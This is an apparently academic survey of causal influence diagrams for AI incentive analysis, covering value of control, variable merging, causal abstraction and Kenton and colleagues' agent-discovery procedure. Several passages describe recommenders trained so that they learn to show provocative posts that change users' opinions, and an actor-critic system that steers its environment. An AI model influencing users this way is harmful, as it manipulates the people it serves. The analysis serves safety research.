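Suppose an official tosses a fair coin A. An assistant reports the result, and the report Z is correct with probability 0.75. A scoreboard X displays the report, so X = Z. The agent earns 1 if the scoreboard matches the coin, and its decision affects nothing.

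With the report in the diagram, the scoreboard's only parent is Z. An agent that controlled the scoreboard could do no better than have it display the report, as it already does. Expected utility is 0.75 with or without control, so the VoC of the scoreboard is zero.

If the modeller removes the report, the scoreboard's parent becomes the coin, A, and the scoreboard differs from the coin a quarter of the time. An agent that controlled the scoreboard could set X = A and earn 1 every time, so the scoreboard's VoC is 0.25.

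Both models are accurate and agree on every counterfactual about the coin and the scoreboard, but they differ in what "controlling the scoreboard" includes. In the first, the assistant still stands between the coin and the scoreboard, while in the second the agent also takes over the assistant's job.

Correctly removing a variable never lowers VoC, as long as the modeller keeps all the inherited arrows, and inserting one never raises it. When a modeller removes a parent of X, X inherits that parent's own parents and noise, and a new function for X could use them to work out what the removed variable would have been. A VoC of zero is therefore less reassuring when it comes from a very detailed diagram, because a real system that took over the scoreboard might find its own way to look at the coin. Analysts who report a VoC should probably also list the inputs they assume the controller has.

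In this example, both diagrams have an arrow from the scoreboard to utility, so both admit positive VoC under the graphical criterion. The disagreement appears only once the functions and probabilities are specified.

### Omitted common causes

Removing a variable with two or more children generally leaves those children with dependent noise. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* and allow for it in their definition of a model. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) requires independent noise, so the result is no longer a SCIM. The definitions of the incentives still make sense for it, but the graphical criteria are not guaranteed to identify the incentives correctly.

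In practice, a modeller is more likely to leave out a common cause because they never thought of it. Suppose half of a university's applicants are conscientious. They all apply early, and 90% of them pass. The others all apply late, and 30% of them pass. A model earns 1 for correctly predicting whether an applicant passes. Without any information, it should predict "pass" for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. If it sees the application date, it should predict "pass" for early applicants and "fail" for late ones, which is right 80% of the time. The date therefore has a VoI of 0.2.

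A modeller who doesn't think of conscientiousness might reason, correctly, that applying early doesn't cause anyone to pass, and so draw a diagram with no path from the application date to the result. The date is then d-separated from accuracy, so the criterion rules out VoI for the date in every SCIM on that diagram, even though the date does have VoI in this example.

The error also affects RI and VoC, because the criteria for both start from the minimal reduction, which leaves out links from observations that appear useless. If the university gives its model the application dates, the minimal reduction of the faulty diagram has no arrow from the date to the prediction. The diagram therefore seems to rule out an RI on the date, even though every optimal predictor responds to it. Everitt and colleagues mention a version of this risk for fairness, in which a predictor can in effect gain access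 to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations between the attribute and what the predictor observes.

The ICI criterion avoids this problem because it uses only directed paths. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X, and if none leads from X to a utility, changing X does not change utility. Both facts hold for any values of the noise variables, so the proof does not need to assume that these variables are independent. So if a modeller overlooks a common cause that the decision does not affect, but has the other arrows right, a conclusion of "no ICI" is still correct.

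If the decision does affect the common cause, erasing it may also erase a directed path, and the modeller needs the extra arrows that Evans's procedure supplies. Even with the right arrows, a model fitted to data can miss an incentive. In the linked model of the previous section, W depended on the decision, X copied W, and utility was D + (X xor W). X and W never differ in normal operation, so a modeller who didn't know about W would see only that utility always equals D. Assuming independent noise, the natural model to fit is U = D, which has no ICI on X, although the true model does.

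When the modeller knows about a common cause, the simplest remedy is to keep it in the diagram as an ordinary chance node without an information link. Everitt and colleagues allow unobserved nodes, and the criteria then apply as usual. Common causes that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. One warning sign is a correlation in the data between two variables that are unrelated in the diagram.

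### Merging variables

Merging replaces several variables with one. Even merging two variables into a pair, which loses no information about either, can change an ICI.

Suppose provocative posts make users spend more time on a site, X1, and also file more complaints, X2. Both variables simply copy the decision, so X1 = D and X2 = D. The operator values time and dislikes complaints equally, and provocative posts also bring in a little money directly:

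$U = 0.1 \cdot D + X_1 - X_2$

The best decision is D = 1, with a utility of 0.1. If only time on the site took the value it would have had under D = 0, utility would be 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9. If only complaints took their value under D = 0, utility would be 0.1 + 1 − 0 = 1.1. Utility changes in both cases, so there is an ICI on each variable. If both variables took their values under D = 0, utility would still be 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 0.1, so there is no ICI on the pair.

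Conversely, the recommender that agitates its users about both politics and football has an ICI on the pair of opinions but on neither opinion alone.

| Model | ICI on first variable | ICI on second variable | ICI on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site and complaints | yes | yes | no |
| Politics and football | no | no | yes |

We therefore can't infer the verdict for the whole from the verdicts for its parts, or vice versa. The verdict for the pair concerns what the agent gains from influencing both variables together, which in the complaints example is nothing. The separate verdicts matter if somebody is going to interfere with one of the variables. An analyst who looked only at the pair would not foresee that if the operator removed the complaints form, so that X2 was always 0, provocative posts would be worth 1.1 instead of 0.1.

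Merging variables can't make the graphical criterion miss an ICI, because if a directed path runs from the decision through X1 to a utility, a path also runs through any merged node that contains X1. But merging can produce a false positive. Suppose posts affect a user's mood but not their connection speed, and clicks depend on connection speed but not on mood. Neither variable admits an ICI. Merging them into a single node for "the user's circumstances" creates a path from posts to clicks through that node, so the node does admit one.

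In other cases merging produces a cycle, which a causal influence diagram (CID) doesn't allow. A recommender may observe a user's original opinion, choose posts, and so influence the user's later opinion. If a modeller merges the two opinions, the opinion affects the posts and the posts affect the opinion. The two have to stay separate, and in any case it is the later opinion that the agent can influence. (With several components that learn, merging can even change what counts as the agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find an ICI in a coarse diagram of an actor-critic system that one natural finer drawing lacks.)

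### What it means to set a merged variable

Replacing two variables with their sum, rather than with a pair, loses information and can leave an intervention on the sum without a definite meaning. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) illustrated this problem with cholesterol, and Rubenstein and colleagues repeat the example.

Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced the disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. One diet can raise the total by raising LDL and another by raising HDL, with opposite effects on the heart. Total cholesterol had no single correct effect on heart disease, because "set total cholesterol to this level" describes many different interventions.

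The same ambiguity affects incentive questions. Suppose a diet app's utility is HDL minus LDL. On a patient's usual diet, both are 2 (in some unit), so total cholesterol is 4 and utility is 0. The app recommends a diet that raises HDL to 3, which brings the total to 5 and utility to 1. To check for an ICI on total cholesterol, an analyst has to return the total to 4 while leaving the rest of the situation alone. If HDL falls back to 2, utility drops to 0 and there is an ICI. If instead HDL falls to 2.5 and LDL to 1.5, utility stays at 1 and there is no ICI.

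Treating LDL and HDL as a pair removes the difficulty. The usual diet gives the pair one definite value, (2, 2), at which utility is 0. There is an ICI on the pair.

A user's "opinion", "engagement" or "trust" could easily be like total cholesterol. If a survey averages answers to twenty questions into one score, there are many ways to change the score, and some might affect clicks while others don't. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and how to intervene on it. They also advise making variables logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A diagram with separate nodes for LDL, HDL and their total would break this rule, since nobody can set the three independently.

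Sometimes a modeller can stipulate what it means to observe or intervene on a merged node. Kenton and colleagues do this for a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. They draw two rounds, with extra nodes for the rules behind the choice and the reward in each round. Then they marginalise the first round's choice and reward, and merge each rule node from the first round with its counterpart in the second. Observing a merged node means observing its second-round version, and intervening on it means setting both versions. They leave a general account of marginalisation for decision problems to future work.

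### When a coarse model gives the same answers as a fine one

Rubenstein and colleagues propose a test for whether a coarse model is faithful to a fine one. It needs two maps. The first, τ, turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model, for example by adding LDL and HDL. The second, ω, pairs each intervention that the modeller allows on the fine model with one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

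$\tau\big(P_{\text{fine}}^{do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}^{do(\omega(i))}$

In words, intervening on the fine model and then coarsening the result gives the same probabilities as coarsening first and then making the corresponding coarse intervention.

There are two conditions on ω. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that it describes something that could be done. And if one fine intervention adds to another, its coarse counterpart must add to the other's coarse counterpart. In one of the paper's examples, two quantities always cancel, so their sum is zero. Without the second condition, ω could pair doing nothing in the fine model with holding the sum at zero in the coarse model.

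Total cholesterol fails the test because two interventions on LDL and HDL that produce the same total lead to different rates of heart disease. The paper's theorem about averages gives a condition under which merging variables is exact. Suppose several causes affect several outcomes linearly, and the only interventions set all the causes at once, all the outcomes at once, or both. Replacing the causes by their average and the outcomes by theirs is then exact if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. LDL and HDL have effects in opposite directions, but if a unit of each had the same effect on heart disease, total cholesterol would be a good variable.

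Whether a transformation is exact also depends on which interventions are allowed. If everyone in a group had the same HDL and no available diet could change it, total cholesterol would be a faithful stand-in for LDL. A new diet that changed HDL would end this, although the old data would still support using the total. Similarly, there is a risk that an AI system finds a way of changing users that its designers did not consider when they chose their variables.

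An exact transformation is enough to preserve VoI if the coarse model keeps the decision, its observations, X and the utility unchanged, the decision does not affect X, and the allowed interventions include setting the decision to any value. The utility then depends on the decision in the same way in both models, in every situation the agent could observe, so the best policies and the value of observing X are also the same.

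RI and ICI need more than this. The two school lotteries from the previous section give the same probabilities under every intervention, so each is an exact transformation of the other, and both maps leave everything unchanged. Yet only the crossed lottery has a response incentive on the student's group. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with counterfactuals.

Beckers and Halpern (2019) criticised exact transformations because a convenient choice of probabilities can make two models match. For example, if the lottery ticket came up 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the two lotteries would no longer match, because changing a student's group would change the odds in the crossed lottery but not in the plain one. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes their alternative as a series of increasingly strict definitions of causal abstraction.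 The central idea is that each setting of the noise in the fine model must correspond to a setting in the coarse model that gives the matching result under every allowed intervention. The lotteries fail this test because some tickets in the crossed lottery send a student to different schools depending on the group, and no ticket in the plain lottery does.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the criticism does not apply to its framework, which requires interventions to match independently of the probabilities. The framework covers both coarsening and inclusions, where a small model becomes part of a larger one. But it starts from probabilities and the effects of interventions rather than structural equations, so it doesn't supply the functions needed to define a response incentive.

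If a coarse variable stands for a group of fine ones, and the models match case by case under interventions on the decision and on the group, then they agree on whether there is an ICI on the group *as a whole*. They needn't agree on whether there is one on each member. The coarse model of political and football agitation meets this condition, since it gives the right values for the coarse variable and the clicks whatever values someone sets for the two opinions. But no intervention in the coarse model corresponds to setting the political opinion alone, because whether the user is agitated at all then still depends on football. The coarse model therefore doesn't determine whether there is an ICI on the political opinion.

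Few real models will pass any of these tests exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest relaxing theirs so that the probabilities need only be close. This works well for questions of degree. If two models' expected utilities always differ by at most 0.01, their values for how much an agent gains from an observation are also close. A yes-or-no answer about incentives is less reliable, because an ICI exists whenever two expected utilities differ at all, so a tiny error can change the answer. With approximate models, it makes more sense to report the size of the difference than whether there is one.

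### Coarsening for a particular utility

A modeller might need only those effects of a variable that matter to the agent. Kinney and Watson (2020) develop this approach in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, where the right level of detail depends on a utility function. Kenton and colleagues cite this paper when discussing the choice of variables.

In the earlier pass-or-fail example, the pass rates at the two schools were 90% and 60%, so the best prediction was "pass" for everyone. A modeller could therefore merge the schools into one category without lowering the agent's attainable utility. This is a bad merger by the standards of Rubenstein and colleagues, because moving a student from one school to the other changes the student's chance of passing.

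The merge also depends on the payoffs staying the same. Suppose the university starts deducting 1 for each wrong prediction of "pass". Predicting "pass" for everyone now earns 0.8 on average at the first school and 0.2 at the second, or 0.5 overall. Predicting "fail" at the second school earns 0.4, so a predictor that can tell the schools apart earns 0.6 overall. The school therefore now has a VoI of 0.1, which the merged model can't represent. Coarsening relative to a utility is reasonable for predicting a finished system with a fixed objective, but it is a poor starting point for comparing several objectives, which is what designers often want incentive analysis for.

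### Building a model from parts

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend SCIMs so that small decision models can be joined into large ones. Their models can have open inputs, which are variables with neither a function nor a probability distribution, so that another model can supply them later. The models can also limit which decisions are available in a given situation, as when a consumer can't spend more than they have.

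Their introductory example is a consumer who lives for two periods. In the first period, the consumer has savings and an income, and decides how much to spend. Whatever is left earns interest and is available in the second period, together with a second income. The best decision in the second period is to spend everything. The money left over from the first period is a "bridge" between the two periods. A modeller can solve the second period first, working out the best attainable utility as a function of the money brought into it. The first period then becomes a smaller decision problem with that function as part of its utility.

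This is marginalisation with one extra step. Before removing the second decision, the modeller replaces it with its optimal policy, which turns it into an ordinary variable with a function. Everitt and colleagues mention the same technique as a way to reduce a problem with several decisions to one with a single decision. In the reduced model, one can still ask whether the consumer has an ICI on the leftover money, but not whether there is one on second-period spending.

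Splitting the model at the leftover money is safe only if nothing else relevant connects the two halves. Suppose the consumer's two incomes both depend on job security. A high first income then suggests a high second income, so the consumer should spend more than if the same money had come from savings. If the modeller joins the halves only at the leftover money, the two incomes appear unrelated and the model gives the wrong spending rule. The model has omitted a common cause, job security, but neither half looks wrong when examined separately.

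## Which parts of a system are the agent, and whether their rules are independent

The diagrams so far had labelled decision and utility nodes, and an analyst could change one rule without disturbing the others. Real systems have no such labels, and several components of a learning system could plausibly be the decision-maker. When engineers retrain one component, others may also adapt to it. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how we can know that a causal influence diagram (CID) accurately models a training setup. They propose experimenting on the rules behind the variables as well as on the variables themselves.

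### A node for each rule

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues place a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it reaches the chosen side only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse gets a utility U of 1 for reaching it. Going right therefore earns 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7 on average, and going left earns 0.3.

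The CID for this problem is D → X → U. If somebody moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, a mouse that knew this would start going left, but the CID doesn't show this. A mechanised causal graph does, by adding a *mechanism node* for each variable to represent the rule that produces it. Here $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the floor is, and $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be. Each mechanism node has an arrow to its own variable, and arrows can also run between mechanism nodes. $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ both have arrows to $\tilde{D}$. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, or if the mouse slipped 75% of the time, going left would earn 0.7 and the mouse would change its rule.

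The mouse can only adapt to changes it knows about. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same squares repeatedly, so that it learns from earlier rounds. An intervention on a mechanism changes the cheese's usual place in every round, so the mouse has time to adjust. An ordinary intervention changes a single round after the mouse has finished learning, so it can't adjust. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* calls these pre-policy and post-policy interventions, respectively. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives (ICIs) use only post-policy interventions. Even value of control (VoC), which lets the agent choose a new policy, holds the rules for all other variables fixed.

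*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) calls a mechanised graph with no arrows between mechanism nodes an independent mechanised graph. Much of causal machine learning assumes this kind of independence, which often holds for physical processes. For example, countries differ in altitude, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. Kenton and colleagues point out that the assumption fails wherever there is an agent, because an agent's decision rule depends on the rules that determine the consequences of its decision.

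### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

Kenton and colleagues also use this dependence to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their procedure for finding agents starts from a list of variables and has three steps:

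1. For each pair of nodes, including mechanism nodes, hold all other nodes fixed, vary one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Mark some of the arrows between mechanism nodes as *terminal*. An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal if it survives when W's children stop responding to W, and disappears when V's children stop responding to V.
3. Label V a decision if a terminal arrow enters $\tilde{V}$, and label W a utility if a terminal arrow leaves $\tilde{W}$. Everything else is a chance node. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

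The two conditions in step 2 separate ends from means, and adaptation for a purpose from other kinds of dependence. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to care how slippery the floor was. The arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ is therefore not terminal, and X is only a means. U has no children, so there is no effect of U to remove, and the arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ remains. That arrow disappears if the mouse's choice stops affecting its position, because the mouse then can't affect whether it gets the cheese. The arrow is therefore terminal, which makes D a decision and U a utility.

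Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram, including diagrams with several agents, under five assumptions:

- After any intervention on the mechanisms, every agent knows about the change and chooses optimally in every situation.
- An agent that is indifferent between several optimal rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- The experimenter can give each variable any deterministic function of its parents.
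- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- Each agent has at least one decision that affects its own utility, and no chain of decisions and utilities links two agents.

The fourth assumption nearly presupposes what the procedure is meant to establish. If a species' colouring adapted over many generations to what its predators could see, the procedure would label the colouring a decision. One could accept that label, but then the experiments would not have revealed a decision-maker in any ordinary sense.

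The last assumption excludes some systems that matter in AI safety. In an assistance game, a robot and a human share a utility function, but only the human knows it. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In another example, one agent's choice affects the other agent's utility but not its own, and the procedure labels that choice a chance node. Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is right in both cases and that the error occurs when the procedure converts it into a CID.

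Few people will run all these experiments on a real system. Kenton and colleagues also recommend them as thought experiments, and use them that way to answer AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's objection to incentive analysis.

### An actor and a critic

In 2019, Christiano questioned whether CIDs are a reliable guide to incentives, because a reasonable-looking diagram of a common type of learning system leads to the wrong conclusion. In actor-critic learning, one component (the critic) predicts the reward each available action would bring, and another (the actor) chooses actions that the critic rates highly. The critic outputs a list of these predictions, Q, and Y is its prediction for the action A that the actor takes. This action affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The actor maximises Y, and the critic maximises the accuracy of its prediction, $W = -(R - Y)^2$.

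A modeller might treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary chance node. There is no arrow from Q to A, because the critic affects the actor through training, which adapts the actor's rule to the critic's. The only directed path from the critic's decision, Q, to its utility, W, therefore runs through Y. Neither the state nor the reward is on that path, so the criterion rules out an ICI on either of them. An engineer could conclude that the system is not trying to influence the state.

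A simple version shows what is wrong with this conclusion. Suppose the action is 0 or 1, the state equals the action, and the reward equals the state. The critic learns to predict a reward of 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1 and the state is 1. Now suppose an engineer changes the environment so that the state is always the opposite of the action, and lets training continue. The critic learns that action 0 now brings the reward, so the actor switches to action 0 and the state is 1 again. The system has changed its behaviour in the way needed to return the state to 1.

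The procedure finds the modeller's mistake. The actor's rule adapts to the rule behind Y, and the arrow between them is terminal, so the actor is a decision-maker too. The correct diagram has two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W.

But we can't tell from this diagram whether the system has an ICI on the state, because an ICI is defined only for a single decision. Neither agent has an ICI on the state by itself, since the actor's utility does not depend on the state when the critic's rule is held fixed, and the critic's output does not affect the state when the actor's rule is held fixed. Yet together they steer the state, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that a multi-agent concept of incentive would have to capture their joint influence.

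They also give a coarser diagram, A → S → R, which leaves out the critic and both original utilities. At this level of detail, the action's rule adapts directly to the rules for the state and the reward, so the action is the decision and the reward is the utility. There is an ICI on the state. In the simple version, the reward is 1 but would be 0 if the state took the value it would have had under the other action.

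So the coarse diagram gives a better answer than the two-agent one, even though both are accurate. But the diagram with only the critic as an agent is wrong about the actor, as retraining the system would show. Christiano's example is therefore more an objection to careless labelling than to incentive analysis, but it also shows that the definitions can no longer apply to a system once it is drawn in a correct, more detailed diagram.

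In an online comment, Kenton expected the presence of some agency to be robust to coarse-graining, unlike the exact number of agents, but had no results on this. Any such robustness must have a limit, because a terminal arrow needs two nodes. If a modeller reduces the actor-critic system to its action alone, the procedure finds no agent.

### One diagram, two ways of training

The rules can also depend on each other in a way that the CID doesn't show, even when the labels are right. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, and the diagram of that system rules out an ICI on the user's later opinion.

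Kenton and colleagues object that this diagram fits two ways of training the click model, only one of which gives the designers what they want. To illustrate the difference, suppose a recommender shows each user two posts in a row, either both neutral or both provocative. A new user clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.5 and on a provocative post with probability 0.4. But a user who has just seen one provocative post clicks on the next with probability 0.8.

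- *Training on single posts:* The company shows each test user one post and adds up the predictions. Two neutral posts score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and two provocative posts score 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the recommender shows neutral posts.
- *Training on logs:* The company fits the model to records of what past users clicked on when they saw two posts in a row. Two provocative posts now score 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the recommender shows provocative posts.

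In both cases, the recommender's reward depends only on the posts and on the model of the user's original opinions, so the CID is the same, and changing a particular user's later opinion would indeed leave the predicted clicks unchanged. But suppose provocative posts stopped affecting users' opinions, and the company collected new data and retrained everything. With training on logs, the score for two provocative posts would fall to 0.8 and the recommender would switch to neutral posts, whereas with training on single posts, neither the score nor the choice of posts would change.

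The mechanised graph shows the difference. If the company trains on logs, the rule for how users' opinions change has an arrow to the rule for predicted clicks, which has an arrow to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as influencing the user in a goal-directed way, because the policy adapts to how posts change people. The VoC criterion does not reveal the danger for the same reason. Under that criterion, controlling the later opinion has no value, but an agent that could choose *before* training how users react to provocative posts could raise its predicted clicks above 1.2.

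Everitt and colleagues anticipated the problem. They wrote that the prediction must be about whether the original user would click, without "baking in" the effect of earlier posts, and they suggested training on posts offered individually. But this requirement appears only in their text, so someone who checked only the diagram would approve both versions. Farquhar and colleagues also interpret the proposal in the safe way, with the recommender trained as if users' preferences stayed as they were at the start. *Counterfactual control incentives* describes the result as a kind of myopia. In its example, a series of panda posts would get the most clicks, but the recommender ignores how the first panda post would change the user's opinion, so it shows cat posts instead.

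Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision nodes. They consider this a reasonable assumption in many cases and leave the extension to dependent mechanisms for future work. Checking this condition would have revealed the mistake in the critic-only diagram, where the actor was a chance node whose rule adapted to the critic's. An analyst can check it by asking, for each chance and utility node, whether its rule would change if another part of the system changed and everyone had time to adjust.

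An arrow of this kind is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the system manipulates anyone. Suppose last year's posts made many users fond of football, and a company then trains its click model by showing those users single posts. The recommender will show more football posts than if last year's posts had put people off football, so its policy depends on how posts change opinions. But it shows football because users already like it, and would do so even if its own posts had no further effect on them.

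### Thermostats and trained policies

Whether a system adapts also depends on how long we wait and what we count as part of the system. If an engineer rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room got cold. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

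Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The resulting policy is generally not an agent, because it is frozen after training and no longer adapts when its actions have new consequences. One reader of the LessWrong version of their work objected to the wording, arguing that a "learnt policy" is either an abstract description of behaviour or a physical record of that description, and that neither is intuitively an agent. The reader preferred to use "agent" for the physical object that acts on the policy.

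Safety work needs both verdicts. An ICI concerns optimal policies, which the training process finds, so we can use the incentive to predict what training will select for. A frozen policy is not an agent in this sense, but it can still do harm. A recommender that learned to show provocative posts because they made users click more would still show them after users had stopped reacting that way.

The verdict on a trained system is less clear if the system can read instructions. Suppose a language model controls a machine with two buttons, and its instructions mention that the buttons have been swapped. If it then presses the other button, it has responded to a change in the consequences of its actions without retraining. Whether this counts as adapting its policy depends on how the causal model represents the instructions. If they are part of the background, the system's rule has changed, because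 it used to press one button and now presses the other. If they are an observation with an information link to the decision, the rule was always "press whichever button the instructions indicate" and hasn't changed.

Ryan Carey commented on the Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues that their definition works well when variables divide neatly into object-level and mechanism nodes. The variables in the buttons example don't divide this way. The more an agent can observe about how the world works, the less its rule needs to change, and an agent that observed everything relevant could follow one fixed rule.

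### A thermometer in three roles

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer to show that the labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
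| Thermometer and correctness | left out | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | left out |

In the full model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory read blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale, so the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model leaves out correctness, the blueprint adapts to how the factory turns blueprints into thermometers, as if the designer wanted a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake.

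Kenton and colleagues describe all three results as reasonable and say they don't contradict each other. The thermometer's mechanism node means something different in each model that has it. In the model with the blueprint, it represents how the factory turns blueprints into thermometers. In the model without the blueprint, it represents which thermometers get made, and so includes the designer's choices.

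In general, when a modeller leaves out a utility, the procedure labels its parents as utilities if they are in the model, and when a modeller leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the decision's children as decisions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a variable's type is "only meaningful relative to the choice of which variables are included". The earlier guarantee that removing a variable preserves ICIs does not apply here because it required the modeller to keep the decision and the utilities.

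Some of this relativity is harmless. Anyone who knows how the three thermometer models are related can translate between them, and all three have an agent that acts to bring about some result. Mistaking a means for an end is more serious. If the model omits correctness, the analyst will conclude that the designer values thermometers marked in Celsius. When the country changes to Fahrenheit, the designer's values will seem to change, although the full model predicts the new design without any change in values. An analyst who labels a recommender's goal "engagement" could be surprised in the same way if the company rewards it for something that engagement usually leads to.

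### Whether agency depends on the frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise from cases like these. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

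One could draw the agent's boundary around a whole neural network, or around only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents*, whose results depend on the choice of variables. They also point out that any system can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Adaptation raises the same difficulty as the language model with two buttons, because a fixed policy's output varies with its input but is always the same for a given input.

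Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. They claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables identifies an agent and another refutes the presence of one. But if a model leaves out everything a system is trying to affect, failing to find an agent in that model doesn't show that the system has none. Kenton and colleagues state that their procedure can find a decision only if the model includes the decision's utility or a variable on the causal path to it. In physics, velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but there are exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues give neither a formal definition of their frames nor rules for converting between them, and they leave the definition and a proof of their main claim to future work.

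The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we should treat a system as an agent when this is useful for understanding it. Abel and colleagues propose making this precise in terms of predictive or explanatory power, which gives a way to choose between frames. By that standard, the coarse diagram of the actor-critic system is better than the critic-only diagram, because only the coarse one predicts that the system will restore the state after an engineer rewires the environment. A verdict that depends on the frame can therefore still be wrong, since people can check the frame's consequences.

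Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They mainly criticise a proposal by MacDermott and colleagues to use CIDs to measure how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a given utility.

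In some of their counterexamples, behaviour carries no information. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Experiments on the mechanisms can deal with both cases, because the experimenter can put cheese in one corner, let the mouse learn where it is, and see whether the mouse changes its behaviour, which a stone would not do.

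Rajcic and Søgaard also object that CIDs presuppose a single agent in an otherwise random environment. When two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about the other, and the computation needed to find their best strategies grows exponentially. This is a fair criticism of the single-decision definitions, and the same limitation applies to the actor-critic system. But being hard to compute doesn't make something subjective. Which chess moves lose is a matter of fact, even though nobody can compute perfect play. Kenton and colleagues' diagrams also allow several agents, and their mechanised graphs allow cycles among the agents' rules.

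The paper's own experiment tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The further classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can implement the same goal, though they admit that their choice of classifier might explain the result. Even if they are right about the weights, there could still be a fact about what each network had learned. The tasks were different, so running each network on both would presumably have revealed which one it had learned.

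Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. It might want the cheese now or to save it for later. An experimenter can test each distinction, for example by swapping the cheese for a different kind and seeing whether the mouse still comes. But each test needs its own variable and intervention, and there are always more distinctions to draw. Experiments can rule out particular goals but can't establish a single correct description of what the mouse wants.

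Incentive analysis is still possible despite this, because the analyst doesn't have to discover the goal. An ICI is a claim about what would be useful *given* a certain utility, and when engineers have written the reward function, they know what training optimises. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful tools whose assumptions are only heuristics. They ask researchers to state those assumptions prominently and limit the methods to suitable settings. For a CID, that would mean reporting why the analyst labelled particular variables as decisions or utilities, along with the incentives that follow.

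### Where the utility nodes go

One might hope for a principle that derives the utility nodes from the causal structure. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a principle that comes close to this. In an ordinary causal model, once we know a variable's parents, other variables that it doesn't affect tell us nothing more about how probable its values are. Vassend argues that value works in the opposite direction. Once we hold fixed a variable's *children*, other variables that don't affect it should make no difference to how much value it adds. The added value of x given y is

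$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$

Vassend's example is a doctor considering an antibiotic. The drug can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, which a risk factor makes more likely. The risk factor matters to how good it is to give the drug before the doctor knows whether there will be a reaction, but it stops mattering once symptom relief and the reaction are both settled.

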